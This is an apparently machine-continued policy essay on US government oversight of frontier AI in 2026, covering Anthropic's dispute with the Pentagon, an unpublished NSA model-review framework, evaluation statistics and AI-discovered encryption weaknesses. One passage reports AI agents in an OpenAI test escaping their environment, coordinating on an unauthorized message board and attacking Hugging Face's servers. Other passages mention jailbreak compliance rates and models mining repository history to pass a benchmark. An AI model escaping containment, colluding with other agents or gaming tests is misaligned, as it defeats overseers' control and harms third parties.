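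Neither case is over. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the dispute, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

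Congress may also intervene. In July 2026 a defense bill contained language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

#### Reporting to an opponent

Anthropic kept sharing information with the government. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access to its Mythos model in April. On April 17, Amodei discussed with White House officials how they might work together on Mythos. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA started using the model, although the agency is part of the department that had just designated Anthropic a risk. Anthropic's report of encryption weaknesses came later in the year.

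This is some evidence that reporting can continue through a bitter dispute. But Anthropic is a large company that could afford two lawsuits, and the government wanted its model. A smaller developer might stay silent about a finding to avoid a conflict, or share more than it thinks wise in order to keep a contract. The public might not learn of either choice.

Anthropic also had more leverage with Claude than it would have with a finding. It could refuse to sign a new contract because the military still needed future versions of its model. Once a company hands over an attack on an encryption method, the agency can use it without further help, so the company has nothing comparable to withhold. The company therefore has to agree on any use limits before it shares the details.

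### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, chairs it. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

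The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. That week its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build the system through which companies give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Michael also wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, which is supposed to report through this system.

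The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. In September, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which Trump has called "morally binding". The warning about late reports appears to rest on that accord and on political pressure. The companies may feel little freedom to refuse, given what happened to Anthropic.

The confidentiality protection in the Defense Production Act covers information that the government collects under that act, so a voluntary report made under the accord would not automatically receive it. In this respect, companies had firmer protection when Biden compelled them to report to the Commerce Department than they would have when volunteering a warning to a system built by a Pentagon official. The task force could remedy this by publishing rules on who may read the reports and for what purposes.

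Intelligence officials know how foreign spies work, can check a company's warning against secret information, and have networks that are better protected than the Commerce Department's email. But their agencies would also be among the most likely to want to use a new attack. No published rule prevents these agencies from receiving every report, though Clayton's position as chair does not show that they will.

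### The case for letting priorities change

Governments are supposed to change course after elections. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so Trump kept a campaign promise when he repealed it. If a company or an outgoing administration could permanently decide what the government used its knowledge for, voters would have less say over national security. New leaders might also have good reasons to use old findings differently. For example, a test result that looked minor in 2024 could help officials recognize an attack in 2026.

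Trump began by removing rules on AI, but the Congressional Research Service found that some of the tasks in his June 2026 order on early access to new models resemble those in the order he had revoked.

CAISI's testing also continued. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine traces CAISI's current agreements to the process that began under Biden. Those agreements cover more companies than the 2024 agreements did. A company that mainly wants competent officials to examine its models has lost little and may have gained from the change.

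That continuity depended on Lutnick's decision to keep the center and on the companies' willingness to take part, both of which could change quickly. The argument from elections is also stronger for future tests than for past results, because a company can decide whether to accept the new administration's terms before sharing anything else, but it cannot take back a finding it shared under the old ones. Congress, which is also elected, can pass a use limit that binds later presidents until another Congress repeals it, a protection that Biden's use limits lacked.

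### What the new Congress can demand

From January 2027, Democrats will control both houses of Congress. Committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The chairs could use subpoenas to find out which agencies received the 2024 reports, why CAISI stopped publishing its research and who will read the warnings that Michael's system collects. Laws that let agencies keep company secrets from the public generally do not let them withhold those secrets from a committee.

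Getting answers from agencies could still take years. The House Oversight Committee had trouble getting documents from OPM when it investigated the break-ins there, even though it had subpoena power. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to bring charges. The committee can also sue, but that is slow. A company has more reason to comply and usually cannot claim the president's right to keep advice secret. Committees may therefore learn about a finding more easily from the developer that made it than from the agency that received it.

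If a committee obtained the finding itself, it would become another holder, with its own staff and computers to protect. It would also have limited power over its members, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. A committee investigating how officials use AI findings can avoid most of this danger by asking for access logs, sharing agreements and the dates of decisions instead of the technical details.

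## The unpublished US framework for testing advanced AI models

The new committees could ask for the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a seven-page document that sets rules for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. Officials finished it at the end of July 2026 and have shown it to a small group of technology companies. They have withheld it from the public, though the executive order that led to it is public.

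### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three officials 60 days to set up a review system: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the head of CISA. They had to consult several others, including the director of NIST.

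Their main task was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help people make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials. On a strict reading, this determination covers only the threshold, and it is unclear who decides whether a particular model has reached it. At this stage the director does not have to consult NIST or anyone else at the Commerce Department, which designated CAISI as the industry's main point of contact.

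Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials then help it choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the public may wait much longer.

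Trump's order requires "appropriate" rules on how the government may use a model and whom it may tell about the model, but leaves their content to the unpublished framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA may use an unreleased model to attack foreign networks while testing it.

Trump also ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms those that are found, and decides which fixes are most urgent. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already taking in flaws. The White House did not name any participating company, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the framework. The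 clearinghouse is meant to get flaws fixed, but the order does not forbid the NSA from using a flaw before a fix is ready, and Trump did not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on model testing authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Two clauses at the end of the order weaken this assurance. One leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the other prevents anyone from using the order to claim a right in court, so a company that thought the voluntary review had become compulsory could not sue on the basis of Trump's assurance.

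Ten days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which under Biden had proposed quarterly reports from AI developers, used its existing export control powers to send Anthropic a directive. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. Protect Democracy wrote that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first to a limited group of trusted partners, whom the government did not name, and the bureau lifted all the controls on June 30. Protect Democracy also believes that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted.

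### Who has seen the framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official reportedly added that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

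The next day, officials went over the framework with selected companies. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Meta, Google and Nvidia. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so US allies and others outside the process would have to guess at its contents.

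In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

On September 9, 28 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Rocco, who announced their letter for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI had welcomed the creation of CAISI a year earlier, so it was not a habitual critic of the administration. Its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions, but says the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

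### The lawsuit over 60 pages

Protect Democracy, which works to prevent the United States from becoming more authoritarian, had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had not produced any documents.

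Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for deciding who gets early access. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the thresholds. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argued that Americans should not blindly trust an administration that had retaliated against an AI company for setting limits on the use of its technology.

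The two sides agreed in September on a narrower list of documents, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. It did have to supply an index describing each one, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarized. The records were:

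- the seven-page framework, dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May 24, which the government cited as its record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE;
- 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, identifying trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

Officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government withheld the partners' names partly because it had taken them from confidential customer lists. This suggests developers propose their own customers and officials choose among them. If so, a hospital or software project that is not already a customer of a leading AI company may have no way to get early access.

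The government withheld the framework mainly because it said releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cited protects only properly classified information, yet in August the White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified all or part of it later, which the rules permit under certain conditions. The government also cited an exemption for internal deliberations and communications with the president. That argument looks weaker, because courts do not usually treat a finished policy as deliberation, especially if officials have shared it with outside companies.

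Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by November 6. Judges tend to defer to agencies on national security, but they can read a withheld document in private to check whether the agency described it accurately.

### The reported rejections

VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The column does not name the models, give the government's reasons or identify an official who confirmed the claim.

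The column's "several" might include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since "pulled back" fairly describes what happened to them in June. If so, the column adds less than it first appears to. If officials have instead stopped models the public has never heard of, companies effectively need the government's permission to release a model, even though Trump said his order did not require it.

It is unclear how officials could reject a model under a voluntary system. They could threaten to use export controls again. A company might also withdraw a model when asked, to avoid the kind of treatment Anthropic received from the Pentagon. In August, Constantin (2026) warned in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that undisclosed thresholds would in practice create a gate that nobody could challenge. If a company withdraws a model after a phone call, there may be no official decision for a court to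 review.

The companies may also have agreed with the government's decisions. A developer whose model proves unexpectedly good at breaking into computers has its own reasons to delay its release. VandeHei approved of the NSA's role and thought it had probably influenced Trump's choice of the intelligence director to lead the Super Intelligence Force. But without the names of the models, outsiders cannot tell whether a company took good advice or gave in to pressure.

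### What outsiders cannot check

The threshold is the most important unknown. If it is too low, the NSA will delay harmless models, and if it is too high, dangerous ones will reach the public without review. It also needs regular updates, because a score that only the best model could reach in June may be common by December. Nobody outside the process knows whether the NSA's director has changed it.

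Test methods matter as much, because the same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on how many times testers let it try. If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, testers who run the attack 10 times have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no success at all (0.95¹⁰). An attacker who runs it 100 times has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Readers cannot judge how reassuring a model's failure is without knowing how many attempts the testers made.

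Error rates are a separate problem. In a hypothetical review of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, a test that catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would flag nine dangerous models and nine harmless ones. Half of its warnings would be wrong, even though it was right about 90 percent of the models. To measure such errors, officials would need to test models whose abilities they already know or follow up on models they have cleared. They have not disclosed whether they do either.

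Companies also have no way to compare their treatment with their rivals'. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the largest companies could prepare for rules that their competitors had not read. Protect Democracy's case page describes the framework as covering only certain models that are not openly released. In a declaration filed with the lawsuit, Protect Democracy (2026) cited an article in which Mark MacCarthy argues that the review should apply to downloadable, open-weight models, where a check before release matters most because developers cannot withdraw them afterwards.

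It is also unknown whether test results may go to other governments. Trump did not address this in his order. The NSA has long shared intelligence with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and warning them about a dangerous model could help those countries protect themselves. But more governments would then hold the finding, each with its own security and spies. A developer might have agreed to this sharing in a confidential contract or might know nothing about it.

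### The case for keeping the framework secret

The White House has argued that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay confidential, according to TechRadar. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, which would make the score meaningless. A developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it to avoid review. Questions written by NSA staff might also show foreign governments which attack techniques the agency knows about.

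A list of trusted partners could be dangerous too. A foreign spy agency that wanted an unreleased model might find it easier to break into a partner, perhaps a small utility company, than into the developer.

The other argument is that the review exists to give the government and its partners a head start. They can use a covered model to find and fix flaws before attackers get anything similar, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024. Thirty days is a short time for this. When WannaCry struck, many owners had not installed the fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The government could probably find serious flaws in a month and get the most important systems repaired, but most owners would need longer.

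These arguments justify hiding the test, the scores and perhaps the partners. They apply less clearly to the rules of the review, such as how a company can appeal and who decides. An attacker gains little from knowing that a developer has 10 days to contest a result. The framework may contain passages that would help an attacker, such as those on how companies deliver their models to the government, but officials could black those out. Officials have told Protect Democracy that they cannot reasonably separate out any part for release, which would be surprising for a document meant to tell companies what to do.

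British officials have shown that partial disclosure is possible. In May 2024, what is now the UK AI Security Institute published test results for five models that it identified only by colors. Readers could see what the institute had measured and how well models in general performed, without learning which model would be most useful for an attack.

### What readers found when officials published their methods

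Given CAISI's record of evaluations, VandeHei exaggerated when he wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* still described CAISI in June as the government's main unit for testing AI. CAISI used to publish enough detail for others to dispute its findings, and the public will lose that if the work moves to the NSA.

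In a 2025 evaluation, for example, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, when working as an agent, was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

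The software developer Eric Hartford, who adapts openly released models, objected that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a security threat. CAISI's figures do not settle this dispute, which is about how to interpret them. But anyone who doubts the figures can download DeepSeek's models and repeat many of the tests.

Outsiders also found faults in SWE-bench Verified, a test CAISI had used in which models repair real bugs in open-source programs. In September 2025, Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported that some models had looked through a project's stored history and found the repair that its programmers later made. Kahn could show this because the transcripts of the models' attempts were public. In February 2026, OpenAI examined a group of tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had faulty checks, which rejected some correct answers.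 Neither problem proves that CAISI ranked DeepSeek wrongly, because every model took the same test, but readers now know to give that score less weight. If the NSA's benchmark has similar faults, the people most likely to find them are the few who built it and the developers whose models were tested on it.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack in three out of 10 attempts. Because the institute published both numbers, readers can work out that, with so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The institute also warned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. People who found the result alarming and people who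 thought it was overblown could use the same facts.

Even a serious security failure can be open to outside study. In July 2026, AI models in an internal test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

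Protect Democracy used this case to argue that secrecy hampers safety research. The people studying the failure cannot know whether the government's review would catch a similar one, or whether their remedies conflict with what officials require. But OpenAI chose the investigators and controlled their access, so the inquiry was not fully independent.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The best-documented example of harm from hidden disagreement comes from military intelligence. In September 2002, senators about to vote on war with Iraq asked for a formal assessment of its weapons. US intelligence agencies took about three weeks to write a classified National Intelligence Estimate, which they finished on October 1. They released a much shorter public paper on October 4, and Congress authorized the war the next week.

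In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two versions in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*. The public paper often omitted phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", so opinions read like facts. It also omitted or blurred several warnings and disagreements.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, but with "little specific information" about the stockpile | Probably a few hundred metric tons, without that warning |
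| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium; the Energy and State Departments disagreed | "Some" specialists disagreed, with no agencies named |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubted that their main purpose was to deliver chemical or biological agents | No mention of the disagreement |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by several means | The same, with an added reference to the US homeland as a possible target |

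The missing names were important because the Energy Department employs the government's experts on uranium enrichment, and the Air Force knew more than other agencies about drones. A reader who learned only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes could not tell that the best-qualified department was among them. The committee concluded that removing the intelligence agencies' caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

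After the March 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. They also concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, so the experts had been right to doubt that the tubes were for nuclear use.

Some members of Congress could have read the doubts before they voted, because the classified estimate was available to them in secure rooms. But the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond its five-page summary. Those who knew about the disagreements could not describe them in public. Richard Durbin, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, told the Senate in 2007 that its members had heard different information from the public but had been sworn to secrecy.

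Outsiders corrected one mistake quickly once they had the evidence. In October 2002 the United States obtained documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 2003. On March 7, less than two weeks before the war began, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

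A similar failure could happen with AI. Suppose the NSA's director decides that a model falls below the threshold, while CISA's specialists think it could help attack water systems. The director must consult CISA but doesn't have to follow its advice or record its objection where others can see it. The public, and perhaps most members of Congress, would hear only that the government had reviewed the model. Officials could also delay a harmless model and hide the doubts of the people who had tested it.

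### Where the comparison fails

Secrecy was only part of what went wrong in 2002. The Senate committee found that most of the classified estimate's major conclusions overstated the intelligence or lacked support in it. Publishing the full text would have exposed the disagreements, but the majority view would still have been wrong. The public paper also misled people by claiming too much. The White House has published almost nothing about its AI reviews, so for now people are more likely to be uninformed than misled.

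It is also much easier to check a claim about an AI model than one about a hidden weapons program. American analysts could not inspect Iraqi factories in October 2002, and few people believed Iraq's own denials. An AI developer can test its own model and complain publicly if it thinks officials are wrong, although it may be reluctant to do so. Once a model is on sale, thousands of researchers can test it, so an official who wrongly called it harmless might be found out within days. But outsiders never get to test models that officials stop before release.

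Officials can usually reverse a wrong decision to hold back a model, whereas nobody could undo the invasion of Iraq. The Commerce Department restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 18 days, though the delay may have cost Anthropic a good deal of money. Wrongly clearing a model is more serious, since people may use it to cause harm before anyone notices the mistake.

Finally, the Bush administration was making a public case for war, so it had a reason to present the evidence as strongly as possible. Reviewers of AI models face more mixed pressures. Trump wants American companies to release powerful models quickly, the NSA worries about what China might steal, and the developers want to sell their products. These interests might check each other, or officials might balance them differently for each company.

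## The encryption weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption methods while testing unreleased models. They told the US government privately. The public first heard about the findings on December 2, but did not learn which methods are weak or how weak they are. By December 6, Reuters had reported that the NSA wanted much more control over this kind of research.

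### What a mathematical weakness is

Encryption depends on tasks that are quick for anyone who has the secret key and far too slow for everyone else. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering the primes from the product takes too long to be practical. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the new weaknesses involve primes. Encryption methods are public and only the keys are secret. People trust a method because experts have spent years looking for a shortcut without finding one, and a mathematical weakness is a shortcut those experts missed.

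A faster attack on an encryption method can be real and still be too slow to use. Suppose the fastest known attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps is 268 million times faster, but would still take the same machine about 40,000 years. An attack that takes 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. Someone who finds the 2¹⁰⁰ attack cannot use it to read anyone's messages, but has shown that experts overestimated the method's strength and has given other researchers a place to start.

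Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks and power grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). It is used to keep messages secret and to create digital signatures, which prove who sent something. An attacker who can forge signatures could send out a fake software update that computers accept as genuine.

Defenders and code-breakers need almost the same knowledge. A software maker can release a fix for a flawed program without publishing the attack, but this is harder with a mathematical weakness in an encryption method, because the proof that the method is weak is usually the attack itself. A cryptographer checking the claim, or a bank deciding how urgently to pay for a replacement, would have to see steps that they could then use against others. Rivals would know where to look if they learned even the name of the method. Anthropic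 and OpenAI pointed out that the weaknesses have always existed, so a foreign agency may have found them years ago and kept quiet.

### From private reports to public warnings

Only some of the events of 2026 are on the official record.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Companies report their progress to the NSA and CAISI | Companies and officials confirm the reports. The timing and the names of the agencies come from unnamed sources |
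| October | Anthropic pauses its AI cryptography research | One unnamed source |
| November | Google pauses its research, and OpenAI does so at around the same time | Unnamed sources |
| December 2 | US agencies publish two notices, and eight technology companies support them | Official |
| December 3 | NIST publishes a short statement | Official |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement | Official |
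| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering new rules | Two unnamed sources |

In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses and closely consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They did not say which agency they told or mention a pause.

In a fuller account that named no sources, VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He reported that the administration then asked them to pause, but he could not establish whether all three did.

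The New York Times had already reported that the NSA made a request to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted the companies to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The Reuters story, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited sources who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. These accounts support each other, although the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people.

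Many readers assumed that the government's warning was about research on lattices that Anthropic had released two days earlier, on November 30. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind some of the main post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin reported that Anthropic shared the results with the government and an outside body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them. Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The companies have since said that the weaknesses they reported privately are unrelated to this research and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

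The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the discovery. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) quoted his remarks in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. At least one allied government therefore knows something about the weaknesses, though it may not have the details of an attack.

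### Two notices on the same day

The NSA signed one of the two December 2 notices jointly with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and issued the other alone. Design And Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* contains the text of the NSA-only notice.

| | Joint notice with CISA | The NSA's own notice |
|---|---|---|
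| Main audience | Industry and the public | Owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive systems |
| The discoveries | They affect "some cryptography currently in use" | Almost the same words |
| The threat | Not "immediate and widespread" | "Significant", when added to existing concerns about quantum computers |
| The advice | Industry and government should upgrade quickly | Speed up the transition immediately |

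Many readers thought the notices contradicted each other. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), another Reuters story, attributed the significant threat to the AI discoveries and left quantum computers out of its opening sentence.

The notices are compatible. In the joint notice, the NSA and its partners denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. The threat could still be widespread but years away, or immediate but limited to a few systems. The NSA's "significant threat" referred to the discoveries and quantum computing together. The NSA was also addressing a different audience there, the people who run military networks, who have to protect secrets for decades.

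Michele Mosca, a cryptographer who studies the effects of quantum computing, devised a simple test for cases like this. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attack becomes practical. Information is already in danger if

*x* + *y* > *z*

An official can truthfully say that there is no immediate threat and still tell people to hurry, because someone can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording messages for this purpose. In June 2026, Trump gave agencies until 2030 to change how they protect the keys of their most valuable systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. If an agency encrypts a file with an old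 method in 2030 and the file has to stay secret for 10 years, any attack that becomes practical before 2040 could expose it.

The companies' statement was more reassuring than the agencies' earlier one. The agencies had denied an "immediate and widespread" threat. Three days later the companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which also rules out an immediate threat to a limited number of people. They may have good evidence for this stronger claim, but they have not published any. Senators found a similar problem in the public paper on Iraq's weapons, which left out qualifications that the classified version had attached to its opinions.

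### Acting on a warning that outsiders cannot check

The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove unapproved methods, including some commonly used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say that anyone had broken these methods. It had never approved them for such networks, so readers cannot tell from the list which methods the AI models weakened. Its technical guidance also allows operators who cannot upgrade yet to use larger versions of some established methods as a stopgap.

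The agency advised starting with hardware because a device's firmware, its built-in software, often checks signatures in a way that nobody can change after the device leaves the factory. An operator that buys the wrong equipment now may have to throw it away later. The NSA told operators to list the cryptography they depend on, decide what is most at risk, and write the new standards into their contracts. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) noted that a deadline for the NSA's set of approved post-quantum methods was January 1, then less than a month away.

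Much of this advice is sound whichever encryption methods are weak. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* had made the transition official policy in June because of quantum computers, months before the AI findings became public.

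The missing details matter more to an organization that cannot replace everything at once. A hospital with enough money to upgrade half its systems this year must choose among patient records, medical devices and staff logins. It could choose well if it knew which methods were weak and whether the weakness affected secrecy or signatures. It would also want to know how much to trust the replacement. It can get independent advice on lattices, because Anthropic published its results and any cryptographer can check them, but independent cryptographers know little more than the hospital does about the weaknesses behind the government's warning.

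In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, an expert on privacy and security, noted that NIST is responsible for civilian encryption standards but had published only one short statement, late on December 3. The statement named no algorithms, and NIST did not link to it from its home page. Academic cryptographers had said little about the private findings. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. The most useful technical information was coming from the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as an opponent.

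The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) tracked the price of bitcoin, a currency whose owners authorize payments with digital signatures. Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on December 1, the day before the government's warning, and was about $43,300 when Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement on December 5. It rose to nearly $44,700 within three minutes and fell back to about $43,200 by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether their findings affected bitcoin's signatures, so investors had to guess whether selling was justified. Anyone who knew in November what the NSA was going to announce could have made a great deal of money, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

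Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, now plan to finish moving their own systems by the middle of 2027, at least two and a half years before the government's first deadline for its most valuable systems. Their schedule suggests that they take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence because a technology company can usually change its systems faster than a government can, and a company that helped cause the alarm has a reputation to protect.

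### The fear of theft

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials wanted a pause partly because China might steal the work and use it to advance its own efforts to crack encryption. A pause leaves less to steal and may also limit how many people understand the attacks. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how to protect their research, so officials could not be sure the work was safe. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

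A pause does not stop anyone in China from doing the same research. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by almost two months, and that by some estimates China's models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and apply to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. This is a rough calculation because the 90 days refers to models in general, and American companies can keep improving their models during the pause, although the researchers who would use those models to find the next weakness are waiting.

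The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made the general argument in Fortune that week. In Anthropic and OpenAI's summary, the argument is that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would freely do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported broad opposition in industry and among independent experts, who thought controls on research would harm national security.

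The dispute depends on whether a rival is more likely to steal an American attack or to find its own. Two American companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that rediscovery is quite likely. If Chinese laboratories are about to find the same weaknesses, secrecy gains a few months, but replacing the encryption takes years. American researchers would then help most by quickly finding out how bad the weaknesses are. If the work needs unusual amounts of computing power or a model that nobody else can build, a theft would help China much more, and the NSA's caution makes better sense. The companies' progress reports could help show which is true, but only the companies and the government have them.

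Giving the findings to the government does not remove the risk of theft. The NSA's classified networks are probably safer than a company's office, but the companies need their own copies to judge whether their products are safe, so a thief could still steal the findings from a company.

### From a voluntary report to possible control

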